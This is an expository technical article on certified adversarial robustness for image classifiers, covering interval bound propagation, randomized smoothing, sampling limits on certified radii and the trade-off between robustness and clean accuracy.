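# Combining accurate and certified classifiers: certified robustness from composite architectures and its cost in clean accuracy

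## Robustness certificates, interval bounds and randomized smoothing

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, returns a score for each class in a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs accurately, but a change too faint for a person to notice can alter the prediction. A change chosen for that purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. A robustness certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction for a particular image.

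Networks that can be certified as robust on many images usually classify unperturbed images less accurately than networks trained only for accuracy. A composite classifier combines an accurate network that has no guarantees with a certifiable component to get some of the benefits of both. Any guarantee the composite has comes from the certifiable component. The two most relevant certification methods here are interval bound propagation, which computes a range of values for every neuron in a network, and randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image.

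### Threat models and three accuracies

A threat model defines which perturbations count as small by naming a norm (a way to measure the size of a change) and a maximum size. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an l-infinity size of 2/255 lets every value in the image move by up to two brightness steps out of 255. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An l2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. For example, an l2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

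The choice of norm determines which changes a certificate covers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten 7 with one bright dot added on the black background. The dotted image lies at distance 1 from the original in both the l-infinity and l2 norms. But the l-infinity threat model of size 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, which are plainly not sevens, while the l2 threat model of size 1 allows large changes to only a few pixels. Certificates can be converted between the norms, but an l2 certificate needs a much larger radius to cover an l-infinity threat model. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 values, so an l-infinity change of 2/255 can have an l2 length of up to 0.43, and one of 8/255 a length of up to 1.74. A certificate in one norm is therefore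 hard to compare with a certificate in the other.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, makes the nearly universal assumption that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and is limited only in the size of the perturbation.

Given a threat model, a classifier has three accuracies to report. Clean accuracy, also called natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier gets right. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a chosen set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that also have a certificate at the stated perturbation size.

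The goal is to know the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the threat model. Nobody can measure it directly for a large network, but certified accuracy gives a lower bound and empirical robust accuracy an upper bound. An input with a correct prediction and a valid certificate is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy. A robust input survives all attacks, including the ones that were tried, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, attacks break 25 of those, and a verifier finds proofs for 50. Clean accuracy is 90%, empirical robust accuracy is 65%, and certified accuracy is 50%. True robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 65%. The remaining 15 images are unresolved, and a better attack might break them or a better proof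 might certify them.

Both ends of the bracket can be far from the true value. At the upper end, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight on which a strong gradient-based attack, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, found no perturbation that changed the prediction. Exhaustive search found one of the same permitted size that made the network predict "two". In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) report that the defence kept an accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 under a standard suite of attacks at l-infinity size 8/255. Attacks fitted to that defence reduced its accuracy to 11%.

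Attacks need to be checked too. An attack gives a valid upper bound only if its perturbations stay inside the threat model, and an earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that let them grow to ten times the permitted size.

The lower end can be just as misleading when it is too low. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images (adversarial training) and measured an empirical robust accuracy of 72% at l-infinity size 2/255. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they list the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. Its true robust accuracy might well be close to 72%. A low certified accuracy can therefore occur even when a network is robust, because its robustness may be hard to prove.

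### What makes a certificate valid

Write f for the classifier, x for an input and B(x) for the set of all inputs that the threat model lets an attacker reach from x. A certificate at x is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x).

This guarantee does not depend on the true label. If a network labels every image "cat", a certificate of any size is valid for every image, so certified accuracy counts only the inputs where the prediction is also correct.

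A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true. Even a method that never issues a certificate is sound, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls such a method vacuous. A method is complete if, whenever it withholds a certificate, there is a perturbation that changes the prediction.

Complete certification is computationally hard. It can be phrased as minimising the true class's score minus a rival's score over all x′ in B(x). If the minimum is positive for every rival, the input is robust. Li and colleagues note that solving this problem exactly is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee to certify some fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would certify. Methods meant for networks of a useful size therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum. If the lower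 bound is positive, the certificate is sound. If it is negative, the method cannot determine whether the input is vulnerable or the bound is merely loose.

In deployment, the defender receives an image that somebody may already have perturbed and doesn't have the clean original. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, explain why certificates still help. If the perturbation is within a given l2 or l-infinity distance, the clean image lies within that same distance of the received one. A certificate for that distance at the received image therefore covers the clean image, and the two predictions agree. Without a certificate, the standard advice is to abstain.

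Certification methods can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic method is always right when it certifies an input. A probabilistic method can wrongly certify a non-robust input with a small probability α, often 0.001, because it relies on random draws. When its certificate is correct, it covers all the perturbations considered, not just 99.9% of them. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 test inputs, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as ten. According to *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022), deterministic methods usually give the best guarantees for l-infinity threat models but struggle beyond small networks, while probabilistic methods can handle much larger ones.

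A deterministic proof usually applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but hardware rounds. Murray tested whether this matters for a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much a network's scores can change per unit of change in the input. The certifier's code came with a formal proof and did its own arithmetic exactly. Murray still found false certificates on three ordinarily trained networks, but only at l2 sizes between about 4×10⁻⁸ and 2×10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. The search found none at the sizes people use in practice.

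Murray then acted as an adversary who controls the weights, adding a huge constant in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. The two cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. Of 9,549 handwritten digits that the certifier passed at the standard size, 24 now had a nearby image with a different prediction. On the CIFAR-10 network the count was 370, or 7.9% of the certified images. It is thus reasonable to neglect rounding for a network one has trained oneself, but not for one whose weights come from an unknown source.

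### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is about the simplest deterministic method there is. It replaces each number in the network's computation by an interval that must contain it. For an l-infinity threat model of size ε, the pixel with value x starts out as the interval [x − ε, x + ε]. The intervals together form a box, and that box is exactly the threat model, since l-infinity lets each pixel move independently of the others. (An l2 threat model is a ball. One can put a box around it, but the corners of the box stick out a long way, so IBP is a poor match for l2.)

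The box then passes through the layers one at a time. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b. Describe the incoming box by its centre m and its half-widths r. In the form that Gowal and colleagues use, the outgoing box has

centre m′ = Wm + b and half-widths r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The absolute values are there because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction hurts. Take a neuron that computes 2a − 3b + 1, with a in [0.4, 0.6] and b in [0.1, 0.3]. The centre is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the output lies in [0.9, 1.9]. Both ends are attainable.

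A ReLU, the usual nonlinear step between affine layers, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the endpoints of [l, u] gives the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. For example, [−2, 2] becomes [0, 2], and [0.9, 1.9] stays the same.

If the box going into a layer contains every possible input to that layer, the box coming out contains every possible output. Applied layer by layer, this means the final box contains every set of class scores that a permitted perturbation can produce, so the bounds are sound. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound of every other class, the prediction cannot change. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives an example with score intervals [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], where class two is certain to have the higher score.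 With [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], the intervals overlap and no certificate follows. The overlap does not prove the network vulnerable, because the box may include score combinations that no real input produces.

Those impossible combinations are the weak point of the method, and two neurons are enough to see it. Let the input be a single pixel with value 0.5, let ε = 0.1, and let the network have two neurons that serve directly as the scores of classes A and B:

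score A = ReLU(x + 0.1), score B = ReLU(x).

Score A exceeds score B by exactly 0.1 for any pixel value from 0 to 1, so no perturbation of any size can change the prediction from class A. For x in [0.4, 0.6], IBP gives [0.5, 0.7] for A and [0.4, 0.6] for B. The certificate fails because the lower bound for A, 0.5, is below the upper bound for B, 0.6. These bounds come from different pixel values, x = 0.4 for A and x = 0.6 for B, though both neurons receive the same pixel. In this network IBP can certify only perturbations smaller than 0.05, even though every size is safe.

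*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it with the interval [0.4, 0.6]. Subtracting this interval from itself using interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 0.2] instead of zero. In a real network, this happens throughout because most neurons in a layer depend on the same pixels. Mao and colleagues report that the error grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

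Gowal and colleagues partly remedy this by merging the comparison between two class scores into the last affine layer, which lets them bound the difference directly. If the scores are h + 0.1 and h, where h is a shared hidden neuron, then h cancels and the difference is exactly 0.1. But this only works at the last layer, so it doesn't help in the example above, where the shared pixel has already become two separate intervals. More elaborate methods reduce the problem by carrying the shared terms through the whole network. Suppose the scores are 2 + s and 4 + s + t, where s and t each range over [−1, 1]. As plain intervals they are [1, 3] and [2, 6], which overlap. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives 2 + t, which is never below 1, so the second class wins. These methods need more computation and bookkeeping at each layer, whereas IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary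 passes through the network.

IBP's bounds are often too loose to prove anything about a network trained in the ordinary way. Certified training addresses this by training the network on the bounds themselves. In the version of Gowal and colleagues, each training step runs IBP and assembles the worst score vector that the box allows, with the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. The training loss is a weighted sum of the usual loss on the clean scores and the same loss on these worst-case scores. They begin with ε at zero and all the weight on the clean term, then gradually raise ε and shift weight to the worst-case term, typically until the two terms have equal weight. IBP gives much more useful bounds on the resulting network. On handwritten digits at l-infinity size 0.3, IBP alone bounds the trained network's worst-case error at 8.21%, and a solver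 that needs far more computation lowers this bound only to 8.05%. The bound in the training loss need not be sound, as long as the final certificate comes from a sound verifier. Mao and colleagues find that losses that only approximate the worst case, for instance by running IBP on a smaller box around an attacked image, work better than strict bounds. All of these methods reduce clean accuracy.

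### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. It takes any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. To classify x, add random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, run f on the noisy image, repeat this many times, and return the most frequent class. More exactly,

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability that f(x + η) = c,

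where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. The noise level σ is the user's choice and stays the same for all inputs.

The noise is typically much larger than the perturbation it protects against, so perturbing x shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly relative to its width. The shifted distribution overlaps heavily with the original, so the share of copies that f puts in each class cannot change by much. If the leading class is far enough ahead, it stays in the lead.

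Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the cloud can shift. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability of the leading class under noise, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Then g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ of l2 length less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 2.33 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design.

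The proof is easiest with two classes. It assumes only that f puts at least a share pA of the cloud around x into class A. The worst case is the classifier that meets this condition and puts the smallest share of the shifted cloud into A. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics shows that this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with class B on the side the cloud moves towards. The boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, where Φ is the normal distribution function. After a shift of length d, class A keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The theorem is tight in the sense that f could be this classifier, so no larger radius follows from pA alone.

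A shorter argument, which Cohen and colleagues credit to later work, handles more than two classes. For any function with values between 0 and 1, Φ⁻¹ of its average over the Gaussian noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance. So under a perturbation of length d, Φ⁻¹ of the leader's probability falls by at most d/σ and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's rises by at most d/σ. The two values therefore cannot meet before d reaches R. This argument also applies to averaged probabilities, whereas the theorem itself is stated for vote counts.

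Now put in numbers. Let σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.326, and

R ≈ 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

No perturbation of l2 length below 1.16 changes the prediction of g at this input. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius would be 0.64.

The certificate applies only to g, so a system that smooths an image classifier to obtain certificates but then answers with a single pass of f has no guarantee. IBP, by contrast, certifies the network it analyses. Smoothing also requires f to classify noisy images well, and a network trained only on clean images will often misclassify heavily noised ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise to f's training images, with the same σ used for smoothing.

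### Sampling and the cap on the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so one has to estimate it by sampling, and the estimate has to err low. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a large fresh batch, n = 100,000 in their experiments, and count how often f returns the candidate.
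3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on pA that holds with probability 1 − α, with α = 0.001.
4. Set pB = 1 − pA. If the bound on pA exceeds one half, return the candidate class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because choosing the class and measuring its lead on the same draws would bias the estimated lead upward. When pB = 1 − pA, we have Φ⁻¹(pB) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), so the radius in the theorem simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA).

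The confidence bound reduces the certified radius only slightly when the number of noisy copies, n, is large, but the reduction grows as n shrinks. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies go to the candidate class. With 100,000 copies, the bound on pA is about 0.989 and the certified radius is just under 1.15, close to the ideal 1.16. With 1,000 copies and the same vote share, the bound is about 0.976 and the radius is about 0.99.

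Setting pB = 1 − pA is a simplification that can also reduce the certified radius, because it treats all the other classes as one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the resulting one-sided radius with the two-class radius of the theorem. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the runner-up only 10%, then at σ = 0.5 the one-sided radius is 0.13 and the two-class radius is 0.38, ignoring sampling error. A top class with 45% gets no certificate from the one-sided formula, even though it may be well ahead of every other class. The difference between the two radii mostly disappears for very confident predictions.

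Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius, however robust the classifier is. Take the best possible outcome, where all n noisy copies go to the same class. The lower confidence bound on pA is then α^(1/n), because a class with exactly that probability would win n times out of n with probability α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 this comes to about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. So the largest radius that anyone can certify on this budget is

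R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) ≈ 3.8σ.

With σ = 0.25, 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the certified radius is capped at 0.95, so a smoothed classifier cannot certify radius 1 even if f is constant. Its certified accuracy at that radius is zero whatever the network. The cap rises slowly with more samples. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 220,000, and a million samples raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. The practical way to certify larger radii is to increase σ, which lowers clean accuracy.

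Predicting the class g(x) without a radius takes much less computation than certification. It needs only a modest number of noisy copies and a statistical test on the top two class counts. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close to call, and it returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues found that with σ = 0.25 it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. The perturbation cannot change g(x), but it can bring the vote too close to even for the finite sample to settle.

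Certification still takes a lot of computation, and some recent work gives up part of the guarantee to reduce it. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the sampling step with a quick test that needs one forward pass, and tune its threshold on a set of held-out images. The resulting guarantee is marginal. On average, the test approves a prediction that a perturbation has flipped for at most a fraction α of all future inputs, and α is 5% in their ImageNet experiment. An ordinary smoothing certificate is pointwise, meaning that the small failure probability applies to each input separately. A marginal guarantee allows all the failures to fall on one class or one kind of image, so a comparison table should not list the two in the same column.

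### Average certified radius

Smoothing gives each input its own certified radius, the largest perturbation size for which the method can issue a certificate at that input. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) treats this radius as a lower bound on the true robust radius, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and sets it to zero when the classifier is wrong. Authors often want one number for the whole test set. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of these values over the test set, or equivalently the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size.

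Average certified radius (ACR) can be misleading because it rewards high confidence on easy inputs. Since Φ⁻¹ becomes very steep near 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about as much radius as raising it from one half to roughly three quarters on a hard one. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant classifier can therefore have a higher ACR than an accurate one. Its example uses a data set with two equally common classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is wrong on half the inputs, but all its noisy votes agree. The other is right on every input, with 90% of the noisy votes. With n = 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples the accurate one leads, 0.756 to 0.750, but from 200 samples onward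 the constant one stays ahead. Sun and colleagues recommend that the field stop using ACR and report the distribution of pA instead. Papers on composites still use ACR, and they need to report it with certified accuracy at several fixed radii, along with σ, n and α.

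## Why certified networks lose accuracy on clean inputs

Networks trained for certificates could lose clean accuracy for three reasons. First, accuracy and robustness may conflict in the data itself, in which case no classifier can fully achieve both. Second, an accurate and robust classifier may exist, but current training methods may fail to find it. Third, the certification method may reduce accuracy, because interval bounds are imprecise and randomized smoothing adds noise. A composite may avoid some of the accuracy loss caused by the certification method, but a conflict in the data would limit it as much as any other classifier.

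Mao and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 in several ways, and their results give a rough idea of how much clean accuracy certified training loses. Ordinary training reached 91.3%. Adversarial training at l-infinity size 2/255 reached 88.7%, less than 3 points lower, and six certified training methods reached between 67.5% and 78.8%, roughly another 10 to 21 points lower. Even the best certified network under attack had an accuracy of 67.7%, below the adversarially trained network's 72%. At size 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points, and certified training lowered it by at least 24 more.

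### A conflict in the data

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a simple data set in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. It has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input consists of one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

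When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

1. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with more than 95% clean accuracy has to use the weak features.
2. An attacker who may change every feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from η to −η, or the reverse. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class.
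3. The same attacker can hardly affect the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.
4. Now consider an input whose strong feature is −1 and whose weak features look like class +1. It may be an unperturbed member of class +1 with a wrong strong feature, which is true of 5% of that class. Or it may be an attacked member of class −1 with a correct strong feature, which is true of 95% of that class. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases. Answering +1 favours clean accuracy and answering −1 favours robustness.

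Because the attacked case is 19 times as common as the natural one, a small gain in clean accuracy greatly reduces robustness. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data would not raise the limit, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

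This argument assumes that real images resemble this data set, which has not been proven. Tsipras and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets. This fits the theory, since a large training set lets an ordinary network exploit many weak features. It does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images, and Tsipras and colleagues say that networks might rely on fragile features even if one exists.

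*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this example does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. If a member of class +1 has a strong feature of −1, the attack makes the weak evidence point to −1 as well, so −1 is then the more probable label. This is a fair point about what should count as an attack, but it doesn't help a certified classifier, because a certificate covers every input within the stated distance, whatever that input's most probable label.

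### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in common image data sets don't overlap in this way. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If this distance is always more than twice the perturbation size, perturbations can't turn two images of different classes into the same image.

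| Data set | Usual perturbation size | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The house-number figure for training images excludes three duplicate or very noisy examples, and Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar exceptions. All other distances are more than twice the perturbation size.

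If members of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can be right on every image under every perturbation smaller than r. It does this by assigning each input to the class with the nearest possible member, because a perturbed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class. This theorem does not apply to the data set of Tsipras and colleagues, whose classes overlap because normal variables are unbounded. Their attack also needs a perturbation as large as the distance between the class means, while the perturbations usually considered for images are far smaller than the distances in the table.

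The measurements in this reply cover only the images in these data sets, and Yang and colleagues concede that they do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. The theorem also does not show that a perfect and robust classifier can be learned. Its classifier needs the distance to every possible cat and every possible ship, and a training set contains only some of them. Separation is a very weak condition. If well-spaced images were labelled at random, the theorem would still guarantee a perfect and robust classifier for them, but no training method could learn to predict the label of a new image. The result therefore makes it unlikely that overlapping classes explain the loss on these benchmarks, but the features that generalise best from a limited training set may still be fragile.

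### What robust training costs in practice

Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, with some evidence. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's gap was much wider, with about 93% correct on training images and 43.5% on test images. The network was evidently large enough to be accurate and robust on its training images, but that performance did not carry over to new ones.

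Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, switches off random neurons during training. Adding it to one variant of adversarial training on house numbers raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The ordinary network, also with dropout, had a clean accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the same variant's clean accuracy only from 85.6% to 86.4%, still more than 7 points below ordinary training. Poor generalisation therefore explains part of the loss, but nobody has shown that better training would remove all of it.

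*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss across 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks that resist attacks. Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. *VanillaBench* adds several reference points, including the best ordinary model on record, the best one as of the year the robust model was published, and an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

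| Threat model | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The matched gap better measures how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary models often have other architectures and far more training data. However, about half of the matches use a related architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. In the full matched comparison, a robust model beat its ordinary counterpart on only two tracks, and the largest margin on each was about 0.4 points.

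All of these models are empirically robust. Bunzel takes their robust accuracy from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, not from certificates. The gaps therefore reflect conflicts in the data and failures of training, but not the additional accuracy lost by making robustness provable. On CIFAR-10 at l-infinity size 8/255, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, came closest to the best ordinary model, at 4.3 points behind.

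### How interval bounds restrict a network

Li and colleagues note that verifiers can prove little about ordinary networks. Certified training therefore penalises wide intervals to make a network easy to verify, but narrowing the intervals restricts the functions the network can compute.

The dependency problem constrains the weights a network learns when it is trained on interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds. Suppose one layer computes a = x + y and b = x − y from two pixels that each vary over [−ε, ε], and the next layer adds a and b. The sum is 2x because y cancels, so it lies in [−2ε, 2ε], but IBP gives [−4ε, 4ε] because it ignores that a and b depend on the same pixels. For two affine layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, no ReLU between them, and input half-widths r, the true output half-widths are |W₂W₁|r and the IBP half-widths are |W₂||W₁|r, which are equal only if no terms cancel.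 Training on IBP bounds therefore favours small weights and weights whose products have matching signs. It also tends to switch neurons off.

Mao and colleagues measure this restriction by the ratio of the true width to the IBP width, estimated on a linear approximation of the network. A ratio near 1 means IBP is almost exact and the weights are tightly constrained. At small perturbation sizes, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest ratios, close to 0. Strict training for tight intervals had constrained the other networks more than certification required. At large sizes there was no clear relation, and relaxing the constraint carelessly could reduce certified accuracy.

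Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that some of the restriction is unavoidable. Their example has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in one class and 0 in the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be robust at each point for every radius below 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can achieve this robustness, but IBP cannot prove it for any ReLU network. The score of such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be exactly zero at both −1 and 1. They show that whenever a ReLU network gives two inputs the same score, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that score. The bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore include zero, so IBP cannot certify the point 0 at every radius below 1.

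This theorem applies only when certificates are required for radii right up to half the distance between the points. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.106, and the usual perturbation size of 0.031 is less than a third of that. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) restates an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has IBP bounds that are correct to within that tolerance. Suitable networks therefore exist for smaller radii, though they may be very large and training may not find them. The limit is much stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues show that with nine points of alternating class on a line, no such network can get IBP certificates for all nine at even half the maximum radius.

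Tighter bounds remove only part of the problem. Many verifiers replace each ReLU with a simple region that contains its graph, called a convex relaxation. IBP uses a box, and more precise methods use sloping lines. If x and y lie in [0, 1], so does their maximum, but when the maximum is written as y + ReLU(x − y), IBP gives the bounds [0, 2]. Rewriting the formula can help, but Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum gives exact bounds on every box of inputs, even with the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. A certificate doesn't need exact bounds, so this limit on precision does not by itself explain how much accuracy networks lose.

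### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks, contrary to what one would expect. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with five relaxations, for l-infinity perturbations of size 0.3. Training with IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave 86.8% certified accuracy, while the four tighter ones gave between 69.8% and 83.7%. Across six combinations of data set and architecture, a tighter relaxation beat IBP only once, by 41.1% to 40.4%.

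On any fixed network, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every input that a looser one does. With a perfect optimiser, training with the tighter relaxation would therefore reach certified accuracy at least as high, so the bounds themselves cannot cause the problem. Jovanović and colleagues trace it to two properties that make the training loss hard to minimise.

- **Discontinuity.** Some relaxations switch between two formulas for a neuron as the weights change, and the bound jumps at the switch. In their small example, a lower bound drops from 1 to 0 as a weight passes zero. The gradient just before the jump gives no warning of it.
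- **Sensitivity.** In IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in the weights of the first layer. In several tighter relaxations they are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth, which creates many places where gradient descent can get stuck.

IBP has neither defect. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the other relaxations to fix one property, they often made another worse, and no modified version beat IBP. Training schemes that mix IBP with a tighter relaxation can do better than IBP alone, so the paradox does not always hold, but it explains why certified training still relies on such crude bounds. The accuracy lost to imprecise intervals is therefore also partly a training failure, because optimisers cannot yet make good use of tighter relaxations.

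### What noise costs

In randomized smoothing, doubling the noise level σ would double the certified radius if the leading class kept the same share of the votes. That share usually falls, because more noise hides more of the image. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), using the same σ for training and smoothing.

| σ | Accuracy on worst class | Accuracy on best class | Mean radius, correct images only | Average certified radius |
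|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The certified radius on correctly classified images grows with σ. The average radius over all images peaks at about σ = 0.5 and then falls, because more images are misclassified and count as zero. The loss of accuracy is also very uneven across classes. In one example, accuracy at σ = 0.12 was 67% on cats and 92% on automobiles, while at σ = 1.00 it was 22% on cats and 68% on ships.

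Geometry explains much of this. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise moves an input by about σ√d, which is nearly 14 for a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25. If the base classifier assigns a class only to a compact region, most noisy copies of an image inside that region land outside it, and the class loses the vote. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when the region is a ball of radius R and there are c classes, the smoothed classifier never predicts the class once σ exceeds R√c/√d. In their calculation for two classes, 50 dimensions and R = 1, the class disappears at σ = 0.141. The formula shows why smoothing favors spread-out classes over compact ones, but it does not predict the accuracy on cats, because real decision regions are not balls.

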